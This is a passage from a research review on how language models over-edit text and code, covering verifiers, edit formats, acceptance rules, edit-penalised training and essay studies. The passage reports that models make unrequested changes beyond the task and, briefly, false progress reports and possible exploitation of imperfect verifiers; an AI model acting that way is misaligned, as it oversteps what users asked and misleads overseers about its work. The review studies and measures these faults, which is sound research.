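The larger problem in applying these results to minimal-edit correction is that the tasks restructure documents instead of correcting errors. Splitting, merging and reclassifying a document forces a model to handle all of it, and Laban and colleagues found such restructuring harder than local changes. The study also included no checks between edits. Correcting one date 20 times would probably do much less damage than reorganising a document 20 times, although a model that rewrote the full text each time would still have 20 chances to miscopy something. A later note from the same team, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the study in similarly limited terms, as a controlled test of how well information is preserved.

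The 25% figure also comes from models no newer than March 2026. In the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5, so current models would probably do better. The near-perfect results of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on exact feedback also suggest this, but those tasks tested whether a model could satisfy a requirement, not whether it could keep a long document intact.

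### Imperfect verifiers

Most real revision loops lack a program that can report every fault. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied loops that use another language model as the verifier. Their tasks used TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. A model edited the code to follow an instruction, such as removing the teeth from a drawing of a shark. A verifier then examined the code, the picture or both, and returned a score and feedback. The loop ended when the score was perfect or after five versions. People then rated how well each picture followed the instruction.

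The verifiers approved too many faulty diagrams. The best result came from Gemini 3 Flash checking its own edits using both the code and the picture. At the most favourable cut-off score, it approved 95% of the perfect diagrams, but 29% of the diagrams it approved had faults. When the weaker Qwen3-VL-30B checked its own work in the same way, 72% of its approvals were wrong. A false approval causes under-correction because it ends the loop before the fault is fixed.

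Feedback helped Qwen, the weaker model, more than it helped Gemini. Qwen produced 20 to 24 perfect diagrams out of 100 at the first attempt, and 33 to 36 by the end when Gemini was the verifier and had access to the code. Gemini started at about 75 and gained only about two more from its own feedback. Reux and colleagues also tried a dummy verifier that always replied that the change had not been applied. This helped Qwen a little but made Gemini's results worse, presumably because most of the diagrams Gemini was told to fix were already right.

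Gemini did best with a verifier that gave no advice and only scored how closely a picture resembled pictures that people had already rated as perfect. With this verifier, Gemini reached 85 perfect diagrams. Nobody has such pictures for a new task, but the result suggests that a strong model gains more from stopping at the right time than from further comments.

Correct feedback can also be impossible to act on. Reux and colleagues examined 138 revision steps by hand and found correct comments that were vague about where the fault was, gave no direction for fixing it, or covered only some of the faults. Other comments criticised the diagram in general instead of focusing on the instruction, which makes unintended changes more likely. The editing model sometimes failed to act on good feedback, or made changes with no visible effect, such as reformatting the code. Reux and colleagues recommend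 that a verifier check for unintended changes as well as the requested one.

Some evidence suggests that vague requests also do harm in longer prose. In *AutoSupervision* (Li, Jung and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised the drafts of ten scientific papers in response to their human reviewers' comments, then revised them again. Before the second revision, it received either another model's structured report on whether the first revision had resolved each comment, or only the original reviews and the authors' responses. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the two resulting revisions comment by comment, without knowing which condition had produced each.

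About two thirds of the comments were handled equally well in both revisions, regardless of the feedback. Without a structured report, GPT-5.5 handled some comments better in the second revision, but its handling of substantially more comments became worse or harder to check. Reports from GLM-5.2 led to the most improvements, ahead of those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The evidence is thin, with only ten papers and a single model as judge, but the result is plausible. A model that receives the same reviews again, without being told what is still wrong, has little help finding the remaining faults and may change passages that were already sound.

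## Experiments with output formats, acceptance rules and training

Even with clearer feedback and instructions to preserve the text, a model can rewrite passages that had no flagged errors. A system can enforce small edits by restricting the model's output or by checking each revision before accepting it. Developers can also train the model to make small edits by default.

### Edit commands instead of a full rewrite

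A model that rewrites a whole draft can miscopy any word that should stay the same. If it outputs only edit commands, the text outside those edits doesn't change.

In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) compared the two formats by training small models on the same examples in the same order. One model wrote out the corrected text from start to finish. The other edited the draft with commands to move a cursor, insert, delete and stop. To correct the Carrow date, this model would move to the end of "1934", delete it, insert "1932" and stop. If a draft needs no changes, it outputs only the stop command.

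The test set, CoEdIT, contained 1,712 requests to correct grammar, paraphrase a sentence or make its wording neutral. The cursor editor's SARI score was 7.2 points higher than the rewriter's at 100 million parameters and 4.5 points higher at 300 million. It matched the reference exactly about twice as often and needed a third as many output steps.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because returning every input unchanged scored 57.9. The smaller cursor editor scored 57.6 and the larger one about 59, so their main advantage was avoiding the rewriter's damage. Under the usual definition of SARI, an unchanged copy can't score much above 33. Diab's calculation must therefore give credit for adding or deleting nothing, which raises the scores of models that change less.

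Most of the cursor editor's lead came from the requests for neutral wording, where the rewriter often changed text that it should have kept. The rewriter was better at correcting grammar, with an F0.5 of 0.40 against 0.32 at the larger size. Edit commands preserve the text a model doesn't edit, but they don't help it judge which words to leave alone. When Diab gave the larger models sentences that already matched the reference, the rewriter returned 48% of them unchanged and the cursor editor only 33%.

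The cursor editor also left most of the sentences it was supposed to paraphrase nearly unchanged. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform with the same commands.

### Protecting words that are already correct

A system can also let the model write the full text but force it to keep certain phrases. Deoghare and colleagues did this for machine translation. A program labels each word of the draft translation correct or incorrect, and every unbroken run of correct words becomes a required phrase. As the model generates its correction, the system keeps several partial versions and tracks which required phrases each contains. The final version must contain all of them. If the program marked only "1934" as incorrect in the Carrow paragraph, the text before and after it would be the two required phrases, and the model could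 do little except replace the year.

The table gives the translation edit rate between each method's output and a human correction, in edits per hundred words. Lower is better.

| Method | German | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft unchanged | 19.06 | 47.43 | 22.93 |
| Ordinary search for the likeliest text | 18.91 | 21.48 | 19.39 |
| Random choice among the likeliest words | 18.43 | 19.46 | 18.18 |
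| Required phrases from the program's labels | 18.26 | 19.62 | 17.95 |
| Required phrases from perfect labels | 17.74 | 19.43 | 17.31 |

Required phrases reduced edits per hundred words by 0.65 in German, 1.86 in Hindi and 1.44 in Marathi, compared with the ordinary search. But choosing each word at random from the 25 or 30 most likely, which needs no labels, did almost as well in German and Marathi and slightly better in Hindi. Much of the improvement may therefore be due to the weakness of the ordinary search.

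Perfect labels would save up to another 0.64 edits. If the program labels a wrong word as correct, the model has to keep the error. The blank-and-refill system at WMT had the opposite problem, because it forced the model to replace words that were probably fine.

Many languages have no program that can label words this way. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, tested whether a model's own confidence could take its place. They lowered the probability of any word $w$ that did not appear in the nearby part of the draft:

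$$\hat p(w)\propto p(w)\,e^{-\lambda d(w)}$$

Here $d(w)$ is 0 for a word from the nearby draft and 1 for any other word. With $\lambda=0$, the model edits freely. With $\lambda=2.5$, a new word must be about 12 times as probable as the draft's word before the penalty to have the same chance of being chosen. Larger values push the model towards copying the whole draft.

If some of a model's edits are useful, a moderate penalty on edits should work better than either free editing or copying the text unchanged. It did for poor translations into Sinhala. For better translations of literary texts, free editing by a version of Gemma 3 raised the edit rate from 24.98, the rate for copying, to 25.85, and none of the penalties brought it meaningfully below 24.98. Relaxing the penalty where the model was confident gave worse results than applying it throughout, so the model could not use its confidence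 to pick out its useful edits.

The training data probably explains the failure, since a penalty can suppress a model's bad edits but can't teach it to make good ones. GPT-5.2 classified about half of the translators' edits to the literary texts as purely stylistic, and such edits gave the model being trained no consistent rule to learn. In a sample of 200 drafts that translators had changed, the model returned 71.5% untouched, and only 4% of its outputs matched the translator's version.

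### Restarting from the first wrong step

Later steps in a calculation depend on earlier ones, so correcting one step can make the rest wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Thought-ICS, a method in which the model writes its reasoning one step at a time. If the verifier rejects the answer, the model identifies the first faulty step. The system deletes that step and all later ones, and the model continues from the steps that remain. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts the answer, the model finds no error or the system reaches its limit.

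Samanta and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. They report a 15% to 31% gain from self-correction when the verifier had access to the correct answers. Some of this gain probably comes from having several attempts, since a perfect verifier stops the loop as soon as one succeeds. To isolate the effect of separate steps, they also gave models the same reasoning as continuous text and asked them to quote the faulty passage. Models corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions when they could name a numbered step instead. When the models verified their own answers, the method did at least as well as methods that regenerate the whole response.

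Thought-ICS preserves the text before the error exactly but discards everything after it, whether right or wrong. If the model places the error too late, the real mistake stays in the text it keeps, and if it places the error too early, it discards correct work. That risk is reasonable in a calculation, where each step depends on the ones before it, but sentences in most prose are less dependent on earlier ones. The wrong date in the Carrow paragraph is in the first sentence, so this method would regenerate almost the whole paragraph.

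Developers can also train a model to flag and repair a wrong step as it writes. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), such training raised the average accuracy of seven models on mathematics and science problems by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

### Deciding whether to accept a revision

An acceptance rule lets the model revise freely, then accepts or rejects the result. RARR's limit on edit size is a simple example. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) studied stricter rules that keep the draft unless there is good evidence for replacing it.

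The drafts were DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions to 1,319 school maths problems, of which 58 were wrong. Xia's system, GuardedRepair, first uses simple programs to look for warning signs, such as a false equation or a number from the problem that the solution never uses. If it finds any, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes up to three new solutions. Each new solution then goes through further checks, including whether explicit arithmetic supports its answer, and can replace the draft only if it passes them all.

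| Method | Wrong answers fixed, of 58 | Right answers broken, of 1,261 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every draft | 0 | 0 | 95.6% |
| Solve every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.0% |
| Solve only the suspicious ones again | 13 | 7 | 96.1% |
| Write three fresh solutions to the suspicious ones and check them | 12 | 3 | 96.3% |
| GuardedRepair | 17 | 0 | 96.9% |

The two-state model explains why solving everything again lowered accuracy. With 1,261 right answers and 58 wrong ones, accuracy improves only if the ratio of ECR to EIR exceeds 21.7. Solving every problem again had an ECR of 22% and an EIR of 3.7%, a ratio of only 6. Restricting the new attempts to suspicious problems raised the ratio to about 40, mostly by exposing fewer correct answers to change.

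Oddly, the stronger model did worse than the weaker one when solving every problem again. Xia limited repair calls to 768 tokens and required a fixed output format. If the fresh attempts had the same limits, some of the 47 broken answers may be due more to those limits than to the risk of solving a problem again.

The acceptance rule also made false alarms much less harmful. The programs found warning signs in 508 solutions, so they flagged at least 450 correct ones. GuardedRepair damaged none of these in the main run. However, repeated runs occasionally broke a correct answer, so the true rate of damage is probably low but not zero.

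GuardedRepair under-corrects because it rejects some correct solutions. The stronger model produced a correct solution for 25 of the 58 wrong answers, but GuardedRepair accepted only 17. In another test, a much weaker model attempted 1,000 arithmetic problems and got 216 wrong. The repair model found correct solutions to 130 of these, and the system accepted 92. Weaker checks don't necessarily help. When Xia removed the arithmetic check in the first test, the system accepted more new solutions but fixed only 15 wrong answers and broke two right ones. GuardedRepair also made 1,498 attempts for its 17 fixes, about 88 per fix.

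These checks rely on arithmetic, which a program can test far more easily than the meaning of prose. GuardedRepair also accepts or rejects a solution as a whole, so an accepted repair may share almost nothing with the draft.

### Undoing changes that nobody requested

For prose, a system can apply the same caution to each change separately. If the verifier reports where the errors are, the procedure could work like this:

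1. Save the draft and the list of flagged issues.
2. Let the model revise the draft, and ask it to explain any change outside the flagged places.
3. Use a program to compare the two versions and list the changes.
4. Undo every change that neither touches a flagged place nor has an explanation connecting it to one.
5. Check the result for the original issues and for new ones.
6. If the check fails, restore the undone changes one at a time, checking after each.
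7. If no version passes, keep the draft and refer the issue to a person.

Step 4 would undo every change in the full rewrite of the Carrow paragraph except the one from 1934 to 1932. If the draft also said that the toll ended "ten years after the opening", step 4 would also keep the change to "twelve", because the model could explain it.

If the verifier gives no locations, the system can start from the complete revision, undo one change at a time and keep each reversal if the result still passes. Goel and colleagues used a similar method to find which parts of a code patch were necessary. This approach takes at least one check per change, which is quick with a test suite but slow with a human reader.

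The best evidence for undoing changes comes from the scanned texts in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, but the exact locations of the errors were known in that study. In ordinary use, the verifier will miss some errors, and the system will then undo any repairs the model made to them. The system also has to keep or undo connected changes together. For example, the Carrow rewrite joins the first two sentences, and undoing only half of that change would leave a sentence that doesn't make sense.

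### Why rewarding correctness alone encourages rewriting

These safeguards all work around a model's tendency to rewrite, while training can reduce that tendency or make it worse. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Suppose a local patch to a faulty program passes its tests 70% of the time, while rewriting the function passes 80% of the time. If every passing repair earns 1 and every failure 0, rewriting earns an average of 0.8 and patching 0.7, so training makes the model rewrite more often, no matter how much correct code that replaces.

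Ke and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a model with such a reward. As training continued, the number of lines the model changed rose to more than 60% of the number in the faulty program. After training on Python, the model also made larger edits in Verilog, which wasn't in the training data. Its pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its share of precise repairs (correct repairs that change no more lines than the reference) fell from 36.4% to 10.9%.

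Zhu and colleagues instead subtracted the excess edit distance $E$ from the reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}0.1-E & \text{if the repair passes}\\-0.2 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

A repair the same size as the known smallest fix earns 0.1. A passing repair with an excess of 0.1 earns 0, and one with an excess of 0.3 earns −0.2, the same as a failure. A passing repair with an excess of 0.4 earns −0.3, less than a failure.

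Now suppose that the rewrite in the earlier example has an excess of 0.4 and the patch has none. The average rewards become

$$\text{rewrite: } 0.8(-0.3)+0.2(-0.2)=-0.28$$

$$\text{patch: } 0.7(0.1)+0.3(-0.2)=0.01$$

Patching now receives a higher reward, although it fails more often. This rule makes more sense in training than in a finished product, where a large repair is usually better than none. In training, every program has a known small fix, and the reward subtracts the size of that fix. The rule does penalise valid repairs that are longer than the known one.

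### Four ways to train for small edits

Zhu and colleagues planted between one and ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs and used them to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct in four ways:

- In *supervised tuning*, the model learned to reproduce the known smallest fix.
- In *rejection sampling*, it made eight attempts at each program and learned from up to three passing repairs with the smallest edits.
- In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), it learned to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
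- In *reinforcement learning*, it made 16 attempts at each program and learned from the reward above.

They tested the trained models on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping "min" and "max". They also tested them on LiveCodeBench, which measures general programming ability. The model scored 32.6% on it before training.

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
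|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised tuning mainly taught the model to reverse particular kinds of damage. The tuned model fixed less than half of the new bugs and lost almost half of its general programming score. Its edits to the new bugs were tiny on average, but that average covers only the repairs that worked. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance, with about half as much excess editing as DPO, almost the same pass rate and no loss of general ability.

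Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one bug per program, this time including results for the untrained model. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while the pass rate barely changed, from 74.5% to 75.3%. DPO reduced the excess further, to 0.013, but the pass rate fell to 64.0%, so training that makes edits smaller can also leave more bugs unfixed.

They also trained the model with a reward for correctness alone. Its excess on new bugs was 0.189, nearly four times that with the full reward, and its pass rate was lower, at 73.5%. The two rewards differed in the penalty for large edits, so this is good evidence that the reward affects how much a model rewrites.

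The model didn't seem to need new programming skills to edit less. Training a small set of added weights, with the original model frozen, gave an excess of 0.051 and a pass rate of 79.7%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference, which fits their earlier finding that adding one clause to a prompt reduces over-correction.

The preference also carried over to real Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. The trained 4-billion-parameter model changed an average of 35.3 tokens per successful repair, down from 51.9, and a 14-billion-parameter model changed 34.5, down from 40.3. But the smaller model fixed only about 7% of the bugs and the larger one about 15%, both slightly fewer than before training. The averages are therefore based on fairly few repairs, probably of the easier bugs.

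### A gentler penalty

Ke and colleagues designed a reward that never ranks a correct repair below a failed one. Their system, PRepair, first makes its own training data. A model plants bugs in a correct program to create 32 faulty versions, and the system keeps four that differ as much as possible. It then discards any that still pass their tests. This produced 10,242 training examples in Python and 11,200 in Verilog.

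During training, the model makes a group of attempts at each program. The size of an edit affects the reward only if enough of the group is correct, with a threshold of 80% in the best setting. A correct repair then earns

$$r=1-\beta\,\sigma(z)$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its edit is larger than the average for correct repairs in the group. The function $\sigma$ converts this to a number between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.05$, a repair of average size earns 0.975, one a standard deviation larger earns 0.963, and a failed repair earns 0. The reward requires no known smallest fix because it compares the model's attempts with one another.

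With this reward, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share of precise repairs rose from 60.7% to 81.6% in Python and from 36.7% to 68.1% in Verilog. Rewarding correctness alone had lowered both shares. With the edit penalty, pass rates were 91.2% in Python and 68.7% in Verilog, slightly higher than with the correctness reward. These gains suggest that a small penalty is enough when most attempts already succeed.

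Heavier penalties worsened the results. Raising $\beta$ to 0.25 lowered the Python pass rate to 88.8% and the share of precise repairs to 77.9%. With a $\beta$ of 0.2 and a threshold of 50%, the pass rate fell to 85.1%, just below that of the untrained model. Too strong a penalty can therefore reduce the number of correct repairs without making the remaining ones more precise.

Training may also reduce the variety of a model's attempts, which would make retries less useful. The trained 3-billion-parameter model fixed 79.1% of the Python bugs on one attempt, compared with 53.8% before training. But with ten attempts, it fixed 81.1%, compared with 86.5% before training.

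The rewards in both studies use test suites to check whether a repair works. A similar reward for prose would need another method of checking correctness, and a model could learn to exploit that method's mistakes.

### Training grammar correctors to leave text alone

A model can learn grammar correction without a test suite if there are enough human corrections to train on. Staruch and colleagues found that how cautiously a model edits depends heavily on how many of its training sentences are already correct. They trained Gemma 2 9B on three versions of the same data. The first had only sentences with errors. The second was the original data, where about a third of the sentences needed no correction. The third added each corrected sentence to the original data as an example to copy unchanged, so about 60% of the examples needed no edit.

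Precision on the BEA-2019 development set rose from 60.7% to 69.0% and then 71.4%, while recall fell from 58.8% to 57.1% and then 53.4%. Removing correct sentences from the training data was common with older models, which made too few corrections, but it encourages language models to make unnecessary ones.

Staruch and colleagues then tried a different schedule, training the model first on sentences with errors and afterwards only on correct sentences, where the right answer is always to change nothing. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, determined how cautiously the model edited.

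| Learning rate in the final stage | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 65.9% | 58.2% | 64.2 |
| 0.0000002 | 69.3% | 56.1% | 66.2 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.6% | 48.7% | 66.8 |
| 0.0000004 | 77.5% | 40.2% | 65.3 |
| 0.0000005 | 79.7% | 24.8% | 55.3 |

At the highest rate, four fifths of the model's edits were right, but it missed three quarters of the errors. The best setting is also hard to transfer to another model. A 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, trained with the settings chosen for the 9-billion-parameter version, scored higher on the BEA-2019 test set but found fewer errors on CoNLL-2014. Staruch and colleagues suspect the final stage made the larger model too cautious.

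The best setting also depends on how much a missed error matters. The version trained on more correct sentences in its early training had the highest F0.5 in these experiments, 67.2, with 73.5% precision and 50.1% recall. If precision and recall counted equally, it would score 59.6, while the model trained on the original data without the special final stage would score 62.5. A teacher who wants students to see most of their mistakes might reasonably choose the second model for its higher recall.

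## Studies of people's writing and everyday use

Grammar benchmarks compare a model's corrections with those of someone who did not write the text and sometimes has to guess what it means. Using the writer's own second draft for comparison avoids the guessing. Abdulhai and colleagues had such drafts for 86 student essays. They also ran an experiment in which people wrote with or without a model's help, but only the essay study is about revising a finished text.

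### Eighty-six student essays

In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on the claims, evidence, reasoning and wording of every draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with five instructions. They also tried the instructions without the comments.

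They used an embedding model to estimate how far each revision moved from its draft. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar numbers. They then plotted each revision as an arrow from the first draft to the second. The students' arrows are short and point in many directions, while the language models' arrows are longer, point in much the same direction and end in a region that contains no human essay.

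The plots give a number for the size of each model's shift but not for the students' shift. The scale has no natural unit, so the numbers are useful only for comparing conditions.

| Name in the paper | Instruction | Shift in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." | Large; greatest for GPT-5 mini, smallest for Claude |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." | 0.23 to 0.31 with comments |
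| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." | 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini, without comments |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph | Among the largest |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas in more detail and depth | 0.20 to 0.38 with comments |

The "minimal" instruction moved the essays almost as far as the instruction to expand them, and it moved Claude's essays slightly further. The prompt's wording explains these large shifts. The paper describes this condition as a request for only the necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix is an instruction to rewrite the essay. A model could have followed it fully by replacing every sentence at the same length. The condition therefore gives little support to the paper's claim that large shifts persist even when people ask for minimal edits.

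The grammar instruction is a better test, although the expert's comments interfere with it, as when a model is told to "Revise this essay for grammar" and also advised to strengthen an argument. A second measure, of vocabulary, shows how much this conflict matters. It is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their vocabularies diverge. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3.

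The grammar edits averaged 0.32 for Claude, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.48 for GPT-5 mini with the comments. Without the comments, they averaged 0.19, 0.25 and 0.28, so the comments account for a third or more of the vocabulary change. Even without them, the models replaced about as much vocabulary when fixing only grammar as the students did when acting on an expert's advice. That still looks like over-correction, since fixing grammar should take far fewer new words than answering criticism of an argument.

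The sentence in which Claude Haiku reversed "perks" and "cons" came from the grammar condition. The same edit added that tension over the cars would last until production costs fell, a point not in the student's passage. An expert's comment may have prompted the addition, but a comment is unlikely to explain the reversal.

### Changed conclusions

One student's essay began with a crash that injured a roommate's friends. In their own second draft, the student is wary of self-driving cars, would not buy one, and thinks people shouldn't leave such decisions to vehicles. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the essay ends with "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology" and keeps the refusal to buy one, but only for now. The model's grammar edit keeps the refusal and does not add the endorsement.

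Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models often changed conclusions like this and pushed the essays towards support for self-driving cars. They base this on examples and don't count how many essays changed sides. Embeddings respond to wording and tone as well as claims, so the common direction of the arrows doesn't show how many did.

The models certainly changed the style. Under the "minimal" instruction, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, while the students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. An essay that loses its "I" and gains adjectives will move on the plot even if its argument stays the same. Swapping "perks" and "cons" would change the argument but might hardly move the essay, just as one-word changes in the Semantic Audit altered a claim with almost no edit distance. Abdulhai and colleagues found the same pattern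 with a second embedding model, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the first, but this result doesn't separate changes in style from changes in meaning.

The students' revisions are also a flawed standard. The students may have revised lightly to save effort, and the study doesn't measure whether they or the models dealt better with the expert's comments. A large change in response to a request for better evidence may be exactly what the expert wanted. The study gives good reason to think that these models make everyone's prose more alike, and it includes a few clear cases of damaged meaning. It doesn't measure how often a current model would damage an essay's meaning when asked to correct only specific errors.

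### An experiment with a hundred writers

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which participants could use however they liked.

They then divided the 55 people into 28 light users and 27 heavy users of the model. The light users had reported that it wrote less than 40% of their essay, and the chat records matched their reports. Twelve people refused to let it write any of the essay.

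Compared with people who had no model, the heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the result and struggled about as much with the writing. A GPT-4o judge classified the heavy users' essays as neutral on the question 68.9% more often. The light users' ratings and embeddings resembled those of the people without a model.

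The random assignment doesn't show that heavier use of the model caused these differences. The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge on the project's website that they split the results by this choice. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues defined the groups before analysing the results, which kept them from choosing a convenient split but didn't make the groups comparable.

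The comparison that chance does protect is between all 55 people with access and all 45 without. If the light users were neutral exactly as often as the people without a model, the increase for the whole group would be

$$0.689\times\frac{27}{55}\approx 0.34$$

or about 34%. An experiment with 100 people could easily fail to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. The loss of voice is more believable, but also less surprising, since people who let a model write much of an essay have less of their own writing in it.

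Most of this research concerns drafting rather than correction, but one light user's transcript comes closer to correction. The participant pasted in a draft and asked how to improve its "clarity of thought". The draft questioned the saying that money can't buy happiness and continued, "It may depend on how happiness relates to other factors in your life." The model suggested a new opening that included "Understanding the relationship between money and happiness may depend on various factors". This made the understanding, rather than the truth of the saying, depend on a person's life, which is a different and rather muddled claim. The participant copied the new sentence word for word into the final essay.

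### What developers advise

Companies that develop language models see far more everyday use than any experiment can. In *Prompting best practices*, a guide for people who build on its Claude models, Anthropic warns of "overeagerness" in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic suggests telling the model to make only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". Its suggested wording also explains that a bug fix doesn't need the surrounding code cleaned up, that code the model hasn't changed doesn't need new comments, and that the model shouldn't add checks for situations that can't happen. Zhu and colleagues found much the same additions when they sorted models' oversized repairs into categories.

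The guide covers Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but the warning names only the two older models. Anthropic advises users to retest any model-specific technique before applying it to another model. The problem did continue after Opus 4.6, though. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, that model can add steps nobody requested or apply its own judgment about what the task should be. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes an instruction to prevent unrequested tidying and refactoring, which it associates with higher effort settings.

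What the newest models need is less clear. Anthropic's summary of how each model differs from its predecessor lists "initiative and scope" for Sonnet 5.5 but nothing similar for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 may behave much like Opus 5 in this respect, so the omission isn't evidence that the tendency has gone.

Under the instruction for Opus 5, a model that sees a better approach should mention it in a sentence and then do the task as requested. This would also suit the correction of prose. An editor of the Carrow paragraph could point out that the sentence about the ferry is clumsy and still change only the year. The user would then learn of the possible improvement without having to find and undo an unrequested change.

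Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it cut more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It replaced a strict rule to write few comments with a request to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but it doesn't report whether those evaluations measured the size of edits.

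OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends describing the desired result and its constraints, and dropping step-by-step instructions that earlier models needed to stay on track. OpenAI also recommends giving coding agents explicit acceptance criteria. A request to preserve the existing code is still worth keeping, since it nearly halved GPT-5.5's excess editing in Zhu and colleagues' tests. This is consistent with OpenAI's advice, because the request limits the result without prescribing steps.

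In revision loops, a reviewer can prompt unnecessary changes. Anthropic notes in its guide to Claude Code that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some, even in sound work, and that acting on every report leads to needless abstractions, defensive code and tests for impossible cases. It recommends telling the reviewer to flag only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

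### How little is known about everyday use

There is little evidence from everyday use. Developers warn about what their models tend to do but don't say how often they do it, and most of the warnings concern code. Anthropic doesn't publish a measured effect for its instructions on scope, although it reports that an instruction nearly eliminated a different problem, false progress reports by Fable 5, in testing. The warnings are still informative, because a company has little reason to advertise a fault that its customers don't encounter.

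Abdulhai and colleagues studied some text from real use, about 18,000 peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference. A detection program had classified 21% of the conference's reviews as AI-generated. The study compared reviews written entirely by people with reviews written entirely by models, so it bears more on generated text than on correction. The comparison did not include reviews that people wrote and a model then edited, which would be more relevant here.

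Records of which edits users accept, reject or undo would be more direct evidence. Claude Code, for example, asks permission before changing files by default and lets users restore an earlier version, so rejections and reversals could reveal unwanted changes. Anthropic's guide gives no figures for either. Acceptance also doesn't prove that a person wanted a change or even noticed it. Anthropic observes that by the tenth approval people are no longer reviewing and are "just clicking through". Satisfaction ratings can also miss unwanted changes, since the heavy users in the writing experiment were as satisfied as everyone else with essays that they said were not in their own voice.

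## Corrections that require changes elsewhere in the text

To follow Anthropic's advice to make only requested or necessary changes, a model has to be able to tell which changes a correction makes necessary. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) gives an example from a paper about a dataset. If the dataset turns out to have 80 documents instead of 215, an editor has to change the number. But other sentences describe the dataset as "medium-scale", "neither tiny nor sprawling" and "spanning a few hundred items", and these phrases may now be wrong too, even though none of them repeats the number.

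### Research papers with one changed fact

To measure how often models miss such sentences, Kruthof needed papers in which every dependency is known. A program writes each paper from a *fact graph*, a map of the dependencies among facts and sentences. For example, the number of documents determines the size label, and both determine the wording of several sentences. GPT-5 mini then rewords the paper into more natural prose. For any changed fact, the graph identifies the direct targets (sentences that state it), the required updates (sentences that depend on it) and the protected sentences (those that should stay as they are).

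The benchmark has 122 editing tasks, with an average of 15.6 required updates each. About 65% of the required updates repeat the old number, and 12% use a standard label such as "medium-scale". The other 23% paraphrase the label, so a search for the old wording won't find them.

Kruthof also checked whether real papers contain such dependencies. GPT-5 mini classified the paragraphs of 199 computational linguistics papers from April 2026 that presented datasets or benchmarks. In 74 of the papers (37.2%), it found a qualitative claim, such as "large-scale" or "near-perfect", that rests on a number. A paper counted if at least one paragraph contained such a claim, so the audit shows that these dependencies are common in the genre but not how often a typical correction affects one.

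Five models each returned a full revised paper, updating between 14.8% and 70.5% of the paraphrased sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but in one of its failures it left the phrase "limited to a focused handful of items" unchanged when the dataset grew from 90 documents to 195.

Asking Opus 4.7 to write a short plan before editing lowered its score to 55.5%. With a plan, it missed 74 of the 192 loosest paraphrases it had updated without one, and it updated only 23 others. GPT-5 mini showed a smaller loss of the same kind. The plan may have left out sentences, made the model too cautious or taken up room in the prompt. Kruthof's analysis doesn't show which.

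A second set of papers mixed the paraphrases with the easier sentences:

| Editor | Required updates made |
|---|---|
| Program that corrects only the direct targets | 4.1% |
| Program that finds and replaces the old wording | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, returning only changed sentences | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, planning first | 82.7% |
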